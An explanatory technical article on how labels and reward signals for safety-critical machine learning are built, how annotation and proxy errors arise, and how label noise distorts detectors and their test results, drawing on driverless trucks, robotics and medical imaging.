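# Ground truth and reward signals in safety-critical machine learning: how they are built, how they fail and how to check them

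## What a learned component is taught from, and why safety depends on it

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft flight controls, radiation therapy machines and automatic car brakes. Engineers have long built the software for such systems from a written specification and checked the finished program against it. In machine learning, developers instead supply examples of right answers, or a way of scoring behaviour, and an algorithm adjusts a model (usually a neural network) until its outputs match the examples or score highly. A part of a system built this way is called a learned component.

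The right answers are called ground truth, and each one, such as a box around a pedestrian in a photograph, is a label. The scores form the reward signal. People, programs and measuring instruments produce both, and all of them make mistakes. A mistake in the labels or scores can cause a component to steer a vehicle wrongly or misread a medical scan.

### Learning from labels and learning from reward

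In supervised learning, developers pair every input with a label. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe the task as follows: an unknown function *f* connects inputs to right answers, and the algorithm looks for a function *h* that approximates it. It does so by making a loss small:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(h(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

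Here *n* is the number of training examples, *x<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th input (one frame of high-definition video, for example, has more than 6 million pixel values) and *y<sub>i</sub>* is its label. The candidate model *h* gives the answer *h(x<sub>i</sub>)*, and the loss *ℓ* grows with the gap between that answer and the label. Summing the losses over the examples and dividing by *n* gives the average loss. The trained model *ĥ* is the candidate with the smallest average loss, which is what "arg min" means.

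The formula does not include the unknown *f*. Paterson and colleagues assume that *f* generated every label, but in practice an annotator or a program did. When a label is wrong, training moves the model towards the wrong answer.

Reinforcement learning needs no labelled examples. An agent, for instance the planning software of a truck in a simulator, is in some state (its speed, the positions of the vehicles around it). It takes an action, such as braking, receives a reward, which is a number and can be negative, and arrives in a new state. The rule by which it chooses actions is its policy. Training looks for the policy that collects the most reward:

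$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r_t\right]$$

*π* stands for a policy and *π*\* for the best one. The index *t* counts decisions from zero, and *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward that follows the action at step *t*. The discount factor *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Because traffic varies, *E<sub>π</sub>* denotes the average over everything that could happen while the agent follows *π*, and "arg max" means the policy with the highest average.

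Even the discount factor *γ* affects safety. If the agent decides ten times a second and *γ* is 0.99, a collision penalty ten seconds ahead counts for about 37% of its full value. If *γ* is 0.9, it counts for less than 0.003%, so the penalty gives the agent almost no incentive to slow down early.

Sutton and Barto write in *Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of one number per step may not be able to express what people want from a machine, though they find it surprisingly flexible. They also hold that a goal should specify what the agent is to achieve and leave open how. This makes it essential to specify the goal correctly.

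### The signal in place of a specification

For conventional software, a programmer turns each written requirement into code. A learned component's specification is a set of training examples rather than a written document, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025). This is because engineers turn to machine learning for problems where nobody knows how to write down the requirement, such as defining in terms of pixel values what it means for an image to contain a car.

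A pedestrian detector learns from images in which annotators have drawn boxes around people. If they drew no boxes around people sitting on the road, writing "never miss a person in the lane" in the requirements document does not make the model detect them. The missing boxes can also train the model to ignore them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which documents an emergency-braking system for pedestrians in a simulated car, points out that developers of object detectors usually treat everything outside the boxes as negative examples, so a sitting person without a box is used in training as an example of background.

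The examples are also never complete, because no one can collect every combination of camera image and lidar reading. According to the National Academies, safety therefore depends on a kind of smoothness, in which an input between two training examples should get a response between their labels. Under that assumption, a wrong label harms the responses to similar inputs as well as to its own image.

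Reward has the same role for a policy. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes two ways of getting a safety requirement into training. Engineers can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent violates the requirement, or they can penalise violations in a separate function and adjust the weight between the two functions as training proceeds. Either way, someone has to express the requirement in numbers. "Keep a safe distance from cyclists" needs a distance in metres and a penalty for each breach, set in proportion to the reward for arriving on time. The paper treats the attempt as a useful early check because it shows engineers which requirements are hard to encode.

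### From hazard to label: an automated truck

Driverless trucks already haul freight in Texas. The developer Aurora Innovation reports more than 500,000 driverless miles since its commercial launch, according to Financial Express' *Driverless 18-wheelers are hitting US roads. Are they ready for every emergency?* Loaded trucks need more distance to stop than cars do, so they have to detect hazards early. Suppose a driverless truck comes up behind a broken-down car whose driver has stepped into the lane.

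A **hazard** is a state of the system that can lead to harm. One hazard here is that the truck drives toward the person without braking. Another is that it brakes hard for no reason, and the vehicle behind runs into it. The SMIRK developers identified the same two hazards and named them "missed pedestrian" and "ghost braking". They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, since the driver of the car can still brake. The driverless truck has nobody on board to brake, so a detector error directly affects how the truck drives unless another part of the system catches it.

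A **safety requirement** is a condition that a system or component must meet to prevent a hazard or keep it rare enough. At the system level, SMIRK must start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers translated this requirement into limits for the detector, which may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce false detections at a rate of at most 0.1% per image within 80 metres.

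The argument for translating "never" into a miss rate of 7% per frame is that a camera delivers many frames of the same object. For a stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues start from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps set by comparison with a careful human driver. They then account for how many signs the vehicle meets, how many frames it gets of each and how much distance it needs to stop, and arrive at a requirement of correct detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres. If SMIRK's detector missed each frame independently with a probability of 7%, it would miss five frames in a row about twice in a million times. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because a person of a kind that the annotators never boxed looks much the same in all five frames, and the detector is likely to miss the person in every one.

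The distances do not apply to the truck either. SMIRK covers speeds up to 70 km/h. At 105 km/h a truck travels 50 metres in about 1.7 seconds, so the truck's developers would need good labels for people much farther away, who take up far fewer pixels.

A **failure mode** is a way in which a component or a step of a process can go wrong. One failure mode of the detector is that it draws no box around a crouching person. One cause is a failure mode in the labelling work, where annotators skip crouching people because the guideline shows only standing ones. A section below covers random and systematic labelling errors.

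A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Lockridge (2026), in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight*, reports that Aurora closed such a case before its launch. A safety case is usually a tree, in which the top claim (the truck is safe on this route) divides into narrower and narrower claims until a test result or a document supports each one. For the pedestrian, one branch runs from "the truck brakes in time" to "the detector finds pedestrians often enough", then to a test report, and then to the labels used in the test. SMIRK's developers stated this last link as a requirement that all pedestrians in the data be correctly labelled, with boxes at most 10% larger than necessary.

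The SMIRK team could meet this requirement fairly easily because SMIRK exists only in simulation. The scripts that generated its 4,928 pedestrian scenarios also produced the exact outline of the pedestrian in every image, whereas recordings of a real highway come with no outlines. Even so, the team had to exclude people who sit or lie on the road, and the simulator's catalogue included no girls or female road workers.

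### One source of truth, used three times

Developers need ground truth to train the component and to test it before release, by comparing its outputs with labels kept out of training. They also need it in service, when a person or program has to decide whether the component acted correctly on a given stretch of road.

An error that enters only the training labels will probably show up in the test, but one that also enters the test labels may not show up at all. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 60 of whom crouch beside vehicles, and the annotators followed the same guideline as for the training data and boxed only the other 940. The detector misses 19 of those 940 and all 60 who crouch, but the test counts only the 19.

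| | Pedestrians counted | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to the test labels | 940 | 19 | 2.0% |
| In fact | 1,000 | 79 | 7.9% |

The detector's test result is well within SMIRK's limit of 7%, but its true performance is outside that limit. A better detector that found some of the crouching people would score worse, because the test would count each correct detection as a false alarm. After release, if the program that labels the truck's recordings was trained on the same boxes, it finds no pedestrian in the recording either, so the monitoring has no disagreement to flag.

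Keeping the images of the three data sets apart does not help, because all three share the same guideline. The National Academies want more separation, with a verification team that is distinct from the developers, writes its own data requirements and collects its own data. They add that several teams could write requirements independently, and that agreement between them would be a sign of validity. This is sound to the extent that the teams can disagree, so their agreement is much weaker evidence if they use the same labelling contractor or auto-labelling model.

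Commercial developers do not always work this way. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training, testing and monitoring the company's driverless taxis with three models that derive from a single foundation model. These are the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic, which evaluates driving. The Driver is trained in simulation with rewards and penalties. The Critic flags poor driving in recordings from the road, the system generates better alternatives as new training data, and the Critic then verifies in simulation that the fix works. Large versions of the Critic also supply signals for training smaller models and for building evaluation data sets automatically.

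Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that without a robust Critic the Driver risks "grading its own homework". The safeguards it names are expert human judgement, feedback from riders and communities, and a separate onboard layer that checks each planned path against physical constraints and traffic law. That layer should stop some bad plans whatever their origin, but it is less useful when perception has missed a person. According to Waymo's 2025 post, the foundation model also provides signals for this validation. Neither post reports how often the Driver and the Critic fail on the same scene, which is the figure that would best show how serious the risk is.

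Crash counts do not depend on labels, so a large hidden error would eventually show up in them. Waymo, for example, claims a more than ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, over more than 100 million miles. A truck developer has no such count before its first release, and would discover the error through the harm its safety work was meant to prevent.

### Where in development the signal comes from

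Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *Introducing The ML FMEA*, divide development into eleven steps. Most of these authors work at Torc Robotics, a developer of automated trucks, and the pedestrian case fits their list well:

1. Collect data requests: a team asks, say, for night recordings of people on the shoulder of a highway.
2. Collect data: trucks record with cameras, radar and lidar.
3. Ingest data: software imports the recordings and aligns the clocks of the sensors.
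4. Validate data: automated checks look for wrong formats, missing values and outliers.
5. Preprocess data: engineers clean the data and prepare them for training.
6. Train model: the algorithm fits the detector to the labelled images.
7. Tune model: engineers adjust the training settings and train again.
8. Analyze model: they study where the detector errs.
9. Deploy model: the detector goes into the truck's software.
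10. Validate model: engineers check that it performs there as required.
11. Analyze feedback: reports from the field lead to new data requests, and the cycle starts again.

None of the eleven steps covers making labels or rewards. For the detector, annotators or auto-labelling software must label the training data somewhere between steps 2 and 6. The data for steps 8 and 10 need labels too, and whoever reviews field recordings in step 11 produces more labels, which may go back into training. For a policy, engineers have to write the reward function before step 6, and they may well revise it during tuning. The checks in step 4 can reject a box with impossible coordinates, but they will pass an image in which nobody boxed the crouching man, because it is still well formed.

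*The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) has since made the construction of ground truth or reward signals a separate step, which developers are to examine for failure modes like any other. It is not obvious that this step deserves its own safety analysis, because developers of safety-critical systems already analyse hazards, validate data and test models, and every further analysis takes up scarce experts' time. A separate analysis is redundant if this work already catches bad labels and rewards, but their errors go undetected if the work takes them as given.

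## How labels are produced and where errors enter

The source of a labeling error largely determines whether existing safety work catches it. A reviewer can spot a box that one annotator drew wrong by accident, because it looks odd next to the others. But if a class definition has a gap, every annotator who follows it makes the same mistake, and a reviewer who uses the same definition approves the result.

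*Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) examines where such errors arise in the development of automated vehicles. It draws on 19 semi-structured interviews with 20 experts from six companies and four research institutes in Europe and the UK. Most interviews lasted about two hours. The companies included a carmaker, suppliers of safety software and a data annotation firm. A second paper by the group, *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), describes how companies write and manage the rules that annotators follow. Both papers list the same participants, so they count as one body of evidence.

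### Classes and guidelines

Before annotators draw bounding boxes, someone has to decide which kinds of object the labels will distinguish. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (Peng, Saeeda and colleagues, 2025) works through this choice for an urban emergency-braking system, with a carmaker, a supplier that builds the perception software and an outside annotation company. The carmaker wants the system to detect every person. The supplier also wants to predict where people are heading, and the car has to brake earlier for a person on an e-scooter, who moves faster than one on foot.

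The labelling scheme has two classes, pedestrian and rider. A pedestrian is any live person on foot, "walking, running, standing", including someone pushing a bicycle. A rider is anyone on a bicycle, e-scooter or skateboard. Wheelchair users also count as riders, but get an extra attribute because they move more slowly than other riders.

These definitions prevent many disputes, but they don't cover a person who sits or lies on the road after a crash. That person is neither on foot nor on a vehicle, so an annotator who follows the definitions may draw no box. The SMIRK team excluded the same people from its data, but it did so knowingly and documented the exclusion. Peng and colleagues simplified their example, and a real guideline would contain more rules, but the gap still shows how reasonable definitions can produce a systematic label error.

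Class lists also fit poorly in countries they weren't made for. One interviewee's team used a list from the United States that had no class for trams. With such a list, annotators of a European street have to label a tram as a bus or leave it out.

The annotation guideline turns the classes into instructions for annotators. A data scientist at a supplier told Saeeda and colleagues that guidelines cannot be concise and also cover every scenario. An expert at the annotation firm complained of 140-page guidelines. A testing expert at the carmaker said that nobody can write explicit rules for unforeseen situations.

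One of the study's examples is a pedestrian on a scooter. According to a university researcher, it was unclear whether annotators should mark such a person as relevant, and the guideline did not strictly define which pedestrians were relevant. One annotator might box the person as a pedestrian, another might box them as a vehicle, and a third might draw no box. The pedestrian label makes the person appear to the prediction software to be moving at walking pace, while a missing box makes them part of the background. Some guidelines also do not settle whether a construction worker on the road is a pedestrian.

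Peng and colleagues propose writing each rule as a single sentence with fixed slots: when a given situation occurs, in a given environment, the annotator shall take a given action, within a given limit. Each rule also has a reason and an acceptance test. If a pedestrian's lower half is hidden, the annotator draws the box around the whole estimated body, down to the feet, because the software uses the point where the person touches the ground to predict their path. If a person is reflected in a shop window, the annotator doesn't draw a box around the reflection, because labeling it would train the system to brake for people who are not there.

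Telling annotators what the labels are for has practical value. A machine learning expert in the interviews reported that annotators often say they could do better work if they knew.

### Annotation, review and hand-over

Time pressure affects difficult images most. Interviewees told Saeeda and colleagues that annotators often skip edge cases, meaning rare or ambiguous scenes, to meet their quotas. The skipped people are disproportionately those who are half hidden or oddly placed, so the missing boxes are not randomly distributed.

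The direction of an error can matter as much as its size. The carmaker's testing expert warned against "optimistic annotations", boxes drawn smaller than the object, because they cause problems in collision avoidance. A box that is too small overstates the free space beside the object, while one that is slightly too large only makes the vehicle keep more distance than necessary.

Sensors also add errors. If the clocks of the camera and the lidar differ by a tenth of a second, an object approaching at 30 metres per second moves three metres between the two measurements. A box that fits the lidar points is then in the wrong place in the image, even if the annotator drew it carefully.

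Privacy rules can remove data that matter for safety. Under the agreement that Peng and colleagues drafted, annotators who find a sensitive scene, such as an accident, flag the frame for review and exclude it from the data set. This protects the people in the picture but also removes some of the few images of people lying on the road.

Next, a reviewer checks a sample of the work. The same draft agreement has the supplier audit 10% of the delivered frames each week, in batches of 1,000. Suppose five frames in a batch are missing the box around a crouching person. A random sample of 100 frames will include none of the five about 59% of the time. A quality expert in the interviews said that manual checks had fallen from 10% to 5% under time pressure, and a 5% sample will include none of them about 77% of the time. Even if the sample includes one of these frames, the auditor has to recognise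 the missing box as an error.

Reviewers can introduce errors too. The quality expert described supervisors who change an annotation because they read the rule differently. An expert at the same firm recalled that whole subsets of objects, such as red cars, had been mislabeled.

When two annotators label the same object differently, another person can decide on the label, or software can average the boxes. Averaging works if both annotators tried to box the same thing and were slightly off. If they boxed different things, averaging can produce an error that neither of them made. Suppose one annotator boxes a whole person 1.8 metres tall and the other boxes only the visible upper half. The lower edge of the averaged box is then 45 centimetres above the ground. If software estimates distance from that edge, using a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, it places a person who is 20 metres away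 at about 29 metres.

In the last stage, instructions and data pass between companies. Carmakers define what they need, but the university researcher said the instructions are "incomplete or altered" by the time they reach the annotators. A machine learning expert at the carmaker said that some teams explain the rules in meetings and that people soon forget them.

The finished data are then returned without the reasons behind the labels. In Peng and colleagues' example, one rule requires annotators to flag any frame that shows a pedestrian on a highway or in the countryside, because the braking system is only for cities and the delivered data should contain only city scenes. The rule is sensible for that system, but if the supplier later reuses the data for a driverless truck, the truck's detector will train without examples of pedestrians on highways, such as stranded drivers, and nothing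 in the bounding boxes will show that they are missing.

### Eighteen types of error

Saeeda and colleagues built their taxonomy by dividing the transcripts into about 1,050 passages and sorting the problems the experts described. They identified 64 candidate errors in the first round, dropped those with three or fewer mentions, and grouped the remaining 18 under three established dimensions of data quality. Labels are complete if nothing necessary is missing, accurate if they match the real scene, and consistent if different annotators and tools would label the same object the same way.

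| Dimension | Error type | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Attribute omission | A label lacks a detail, such as "partly hidden" |
| | Missing feedback loop | Annotators never learn of their recurring mistakes |
| | Privacy and compliance omission | Privacy safeguards are weak, or unclear rules lead to missing samples |
| | Edge-case omission | Rare scenes have no rule or no label |
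| | Selection bias | Common conditions, such as sunshine, dominate |
| | Synchronisation and calibration issues | Sensors disagree about time or position |
| Accuracy | Wrong class label | An annotator calls a van a truck |
| | Bounding-box errors | A box has the wrong size or place |
| | Granularity mismatch | Labels are finer or coarser than the task needs |
| | Insufficient guidance | The guideline is vague or incomplete |
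| | Bias-driven errors | People or tools mislabel one kind of case repeatedly |
| Consistency | Inter-annotator disagreement | Two people label the same object differently |
| | Ambiguous instructions | A rule allows several readings, or rules conflict |
| | Lack of purpose knowledge | Annotators do not know what the labels are for |
| | Misaligned hand-offs | Instructions change or vanish between teams |
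| | Limited review and logging | Few checks, and no record of decisions |
| | Lack of frameworks and standards | Every company has its own rules |
| | Cross-modality misalignment | Camera and lidar labels do not line up |

Some of these are wrong labels, while others, such as insufficient guidance and missing feedback loops, are causes of wrong labels. The scooter case fits edge-case omission, ambiguous instructions, inter-annotator disagreement and possibly wrong class label. A company that counted its errors with this list would first have to decide whether to count faulty boxes or their causes.

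Four industry experts reviewed the taxonomy and found it useful. One of them, a carmaker's safety expert, compared it to a catalogue of failure modes. The group considered systematic mislabelling, vague instructions and missing edge cases the most damaging problems.

The study cannot establish how often each error occurs or how much harm it does. The researchers counted how often experts mentioned each problem, and experts cannot report errors that nobody detected. Several problems were mentioned too rarely to make the final list but could matter for safety, such as skipped frames and rare objects that an automatic labelling tool overlooks. The few figures in the interviews are individual people's estimates, such as the claim that repairing budget-driven errors costs three times as much as labelling properly in the first place. Saeeda and colleagues do not claim that their findings generalise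 statistically, and they call for studies that link error types to model performance.

Peng and colleagues used the taxonomy to assess their own proposal. They traced the 18 types to 44 root causes and judged that a written agreement between the companies addresses 29 of the causes, while the individual annotation rules address 18. If they are right, much of the trouble starts before anyone starts labelling images. They assessed the proposal only on paper and have not yet tried it in a working annotation project. The proposal also offers no remedy for annotator fatigue.

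### Labels from a rule

A program can also label sensor data by a fixed rule, which costs little. Because the rule always gives the same label for the same data, nearly all its mistakes are systematic.

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) used such rules to label 34,912 samples from three collections of recordings. It tested whether models that process images and text can use a robot's camera footage to warn of danger.

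| Recordings | Unsafe | Potentially unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| HuRoN, indoors among pedestrians | Bumper contact, or a pedestrian closer than 0.6 m | Proximity signal, or a pedestrian at 0.6 to 1.2 m |
| PAL Robotics, indoors | Obstacle in front closer than 0.35 m | Obstacle in front at 0.35 to 0.80 m |
| CrowdBot, outdoors in crowds | Pedestrian or obstacle closer than 0.5 m | Pedestrian or obstacle at 0.5 to 1.2 m |

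A situation with a person 0.55 metres in front of the robot is labelled unsafe in the first collection but only potentially unsafe in the other two. Differences in the robots' size and sensors justify some of this inconsistency, but the researchers pooled all three collections for their main analysis.

Distance alone says little about danger without the speed at which the gap closes. A technical specification for industrial robots that share space with people, ISO/TS 15066, takes speed into account. Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, give its protective separation distance as

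$$S_p = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The first term is the distance that a person walking at speed *v<sub>h</sub>* covers while the robot reacts (*T<sub>r</sub>*) and stops (*T<sub>s</sub>*). The second is how far the robot travels at speed *v<sub>r</sub>* before it starts to brake, and *S<sub>s</sub>* is its braking distance. *C* allows for how far a body part can intrude before the sensor detects it. *Z<sub>d</sub>* and *Z<sub>r</sub>* allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. According to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), engineers assume a speed of 1.6 metres per second for the person if nobody measures it.

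For a robot that drives at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and then brakes to a stop in one second over half a metre, the formula without its last three terms gives 1.6 × 1.2 + 0.2 + 0.5, or about 2.6 metres. If a person 1.3 metres away walks straight towards the robot and the proximity sensor does not trigger, the HuRoN rule marks the frame safe, although the two will meet in half a second. The rule also marks a frame unsafe when a person walks half a metre beside the robot at the same speed, although the gap is not shrinking.

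The formula would make a poor label in crowds, where a robot can never keep 2.6 metres from everyone and nearly every frame would count as unsafe. A rule based on time to contact would probably separate safe frames from unsafe ones better. It would need the speeds of both the robot and the person, because the closing speed is the sum of the two, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out for a robot that can walk towards people.

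Farooq and colleagues had part of this information in the robot's recorded speed, which they used to calculate how early a warning must come but not to make the labels. For the HuRoN distances, they drew on *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of a walking robot. It combined a minimum distance of 0.8 metres and a preferred distance of 1.2 metres from people with separate penalties for moving or accelerating towards an obstacle. The HuRoN rule uses the 1.2-metre distance but has no equivalent of those penalties.

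The omission also affects what the test measures. Farooq and colleagues asked the models whether a scene "may become unsafe soon if the robot continues moving", which is a question about motion, but marked the answers by distance. A model that recognises the danger to the person at 1.3 metres is therefore marked wrong. The researchers acknowledge that their labels mainly represent contact and closeness and may not cover every hazard, and that other thresholds could change the measured performance.

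### Labels from another model

Annotation companies increasingly have a trained model propose labels, which people then correct. This saves most of the drawing, but checking proposed labels is a different task from labelling an image from scratch. A box wrongly drawn around a lamp post is easy to notice, but when the model misses a person, the annotator has to find that person without a prompt in an image that already looks finished.

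The university researcher in the interviews described annotators who trusted the tool too much and "rubber-stamped" its output. Practitioners recommend confidence thresholds, so that people inspect the proposals the model is unsure about. This helps with doubtful boxes but not with objects for which the model proposed no box. If the next proposing model is trained on the approved labels, it can miss the same kinds of objects. A partial remedy is to have people label some images without seeing the proposals and then compare the results. The interview evidence is anecdotal and does not establish how many more errors people let through when a model goes first.

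### Recorded outcomes as proxies

Sometimes an existing record, such as a bill, a diagnosis code or a driver's use of the brake, seems to contain the answer. It then serves as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

The best-known failure occurred in a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined it. The algorithm was supposed to find patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers trained it to predict the cost of care. Although sick people cost more on average, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra care, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than White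 patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The cost records could be perfectly accurate. Comparing the predictions with later bills would have shown that they worked about equally well for both groups, because the bills carried the same bias. The researchers found the bias only because they also had data on the patients' illnesses. The manufacturer then confirmed the result on its own national data. Working with the researchers, it changed the prediction target to a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

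The same mistake is easy to make with driving data. If developers label a scene as hazardous whenever the human driver braked hard, they will correctly label the hazards that drivers noticed in time but miss the pedestrian whom a driver never saw.

### When experts disagree

Each wrong label discussed so far had a right answer, but some images do not show enough to determine one. For example, one radiologist may call a shadow on a scan a nodule and another may call it a blood vessel, and doctors will not operate only to settle the label.

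Armato, McLennan and colleagues (2011) described a public collection of 1,018 chest scans in *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)*. Four experienced radiologists read every scan independently, then saw the other three's anonymous marks and could revise their own. Even after this review, all four agreed on only 928 of the 2,669 lesions that at least one of them had marked as nodules of three millimetres or more.

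The simplest way to turn several opinions into one label is a majority vote, which works well when each reader is usually right. Suppose three readers look for a lesion independently. If each has a 90% chance of finding it, the majority finds it 97% of the time. If the lesion is faint and each has only a 40% chance, the majority finds it 35% of the time, which is worse than a single reader. Voting therefore removes careless mistakes but also subtle findings, which may be the ones a hospital wants a computer's help with.

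In adjudication, experts discuss the disputed cases until they agree. *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods on photographs of the retina. The ophthalmologists' majority sometimes differed from the specialists' adjudicated answer, and 36% of these differences were due to a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel that is an early sign of diabetic eye disease. This fits the arithmetic above. However, adjudication is expensive, and the experts may defer to a senior colleague because of rank. The agreed answer also doesn't show that the experts once disagreed.

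A third option is to keep the spread of opinions as the label. If three of four radiologists see a nodule, the label is *q* = 0.75, and a common loss for the model's predicted probability *p* is

$$\ell(p) = -\,q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This loss is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so training pushes the model towards 75%, and a doctor can see that the case is doubtful. With four readers, the label can take only five values. A difficult image and a careless reader can also produce the same label, so this method does not replace checking the readers.

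Someone still has to decide what the system should do with a doubtful case. Engineers working on a truck might count a dark shape as a person if even one annotator in four sees one, and accept more ghost braking as a result. The radiologists' collection keeps all four opinions, so its users have to make a similar choice before they can count the nodules a detector missed. The scans contain 2,669 nodules if one radiologist's mark is enough, and 928 if all four must agree.

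## What label errors do to a model and to its test results

Suppose a detector's training images show 10,000 pedestrians, 500 of them partly hidden behind parked cars, and annotators fail to box 200 of the 10,000. If they overlook people at random, about 10 of those 200 will be partly hidden. If they skip only partly hidden people, who take the longest to outline, 40% of that group will be unlabeled.

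| | Missing boxes, all pedestrians | Missing boxes, partly hidden pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | about 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Systematic label errors | 200 of 10,000 (2%) | 200 of 500 (40%) |

The overall error rate is 2% in both cases, so a customer who sees only this figure cannot tell the two data sets apart. The detectors trained on them will differ, because about 10 of the 500 partly hidden people are labelled as background when the errors are random, compared with 200 when they are systematic.

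### How missing labels move the decision threshold

To calculate the effect on the model, take a simpler task than drawing boxes, in which the model decides whether an image patch contains a person (positive) or not (negative). Some patches are ambiguous, so let *p* be the true probability that a patch with a given appearance contains a person. For a dark shape behind a van, *p* might be 0.7. A model trained on perfect labels to make as few mistakes as possible reports a person when *p* is above 0.5.

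Now suppose annotators label a share *a* of the positives as negative and a share *b* of the negatives as positive, with *a* + *b* below 1. A patch can get a positive label in two ways. Either it contains a person and the annotator labels it correctly, or it contains no person and the annotator labels it wrongly. The probability of a positive label is therefore

$$\tilde{p} = (1-a)\,p + b\,(1-p) = b + (1-a-b)\,p$$

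With enough data the model learns this probability instead of *p*, and it reports a person when the learned value is above 0.5. Subtracting *b* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *a* − *b* gives the condition in terms of the true probability:

$$p > \frac{0.5-b}{1-a-b}$$

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues prove this in *Learning with Noisy Labels* for any two-class problem in which the chance of a wrong label depends only on the class. If both classes have the same error rate (*a* = *b*), the threshold stays at 0.5 and the ideal rule doesn't change. But missing boxes mislabel only one class. With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0, the threshold rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

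In the pedestrian example, random omissions give *a* = 0.02 for everyone and a threshold of 0.51, which hardly matters. Systematic omissions give *a* = 0.4 for partly hidden people, so the detector reports one only when the true probability is above 0.83. It does not report the dark shape behind the van, although seven in ten such shapes are people. If annotators skipped more than half of the partly hidden people, the learned probability would stay below 0.5 even for patches that certainly contain one, and the detector would never report any of them.

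Engineers would probably set a threshold below 0.5 for a braking system, since hitting someone is worse than braking for nothing. The label errors shift this threshold too. If the engineers choose 0.3 and annotators skipped 40% of the partly hidden people, the detector reports such a person only when the true probability is above 0.5.

One-sided errors are fairly easy to correct if they affect every member of a class equally. The learned probability still rises with the true one, so the model ranks the patches in the right order and only the threshold is wrong. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) makes this point about classifying particles. If engineers know *a* and *b*, they can restore the original rule by setting the threshold at (1 − *a* + *b*)/2, which is 0.3 for *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0. Natarajan and colleagues used such corrections on artificial data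 with 40% of the labels corrupted and still classified over 88% of cases correctly.

Engineers rarely know the two rates. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that in most problems the noisy labels alone do not determine the best rule. One exception is a problem with two equally common classes, but this doesn't cover pedestrian detection, because far fewer than half of the patches in a street scene contain a pedestrian.

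A single threshold correction also fails when omission rates differ between groups. An engineer who knows only the overall omission rate of 2% would lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.49. A partly hidden person would then need a true probability of 0.82 to be detected, down from 0.83. The model can also rank shapes in the wrong order. A partly hidden shape that is 80% likely to be a person gets a learned probability of 0.48, while an unobstructed shape that is only 50% likely gets 0.50. Lowering the threshold enough to detect the partly hidden person therefore also causes false alarms from unobstructed shapes.

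### When networks tolerate wrong labels

Many researchers regard label errors as a minor problem because neural networks can learn from very bad labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits. For every correctly labelled image, they added 100 randomly labelled ones. A random label is right one time in ten, so for images of any given digit, 11 of every 101 labels were right on average, and each of the nine wrong digits appeared 10 times. A small network trained on this data still recognised 91% of the digits in a correctly labelled test set.

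The researchers also tried harder tasks with fewer random labels. A larger network trained with 10 random labels for each correct one reached 85% accuracy on small photographs in ten classes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a network trained with 5 random labels for each correct one had the right class among its five best guesses for 70% of the images.

The effects of random labels on a network largely cancel out, so with plenty of data the network can learn the correct label even when it is only slightly more common than any wrong one. With 10 random labels for each correct one, the digit network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy, and with 50 it needed about 10,000.

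Mathematical work supports this finding for errors that are equally likely to turn a label into any of the wrong classes. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks approach the best possible classifier as the amount of data grows, if the error rate is below (*K* − 1)/*K* for *K* classes. The limit is 90% for ten classes but only 50% for two, as in deciding whether a patch contains a person.

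These results depend on the correct label being more common than any single wrong one. Rolnick and colleagues tested this by concentrating the wrong labels on particular digits. Accuracy hardly changed until one wrong digit was almost as common as the right one. In their experiments, a wrong label could depend on which digit the image showed but not on anything else about the image, so a badly written 7 was no more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one. Annotation rarely works that way, because people make most of their mistakes on unclear images.

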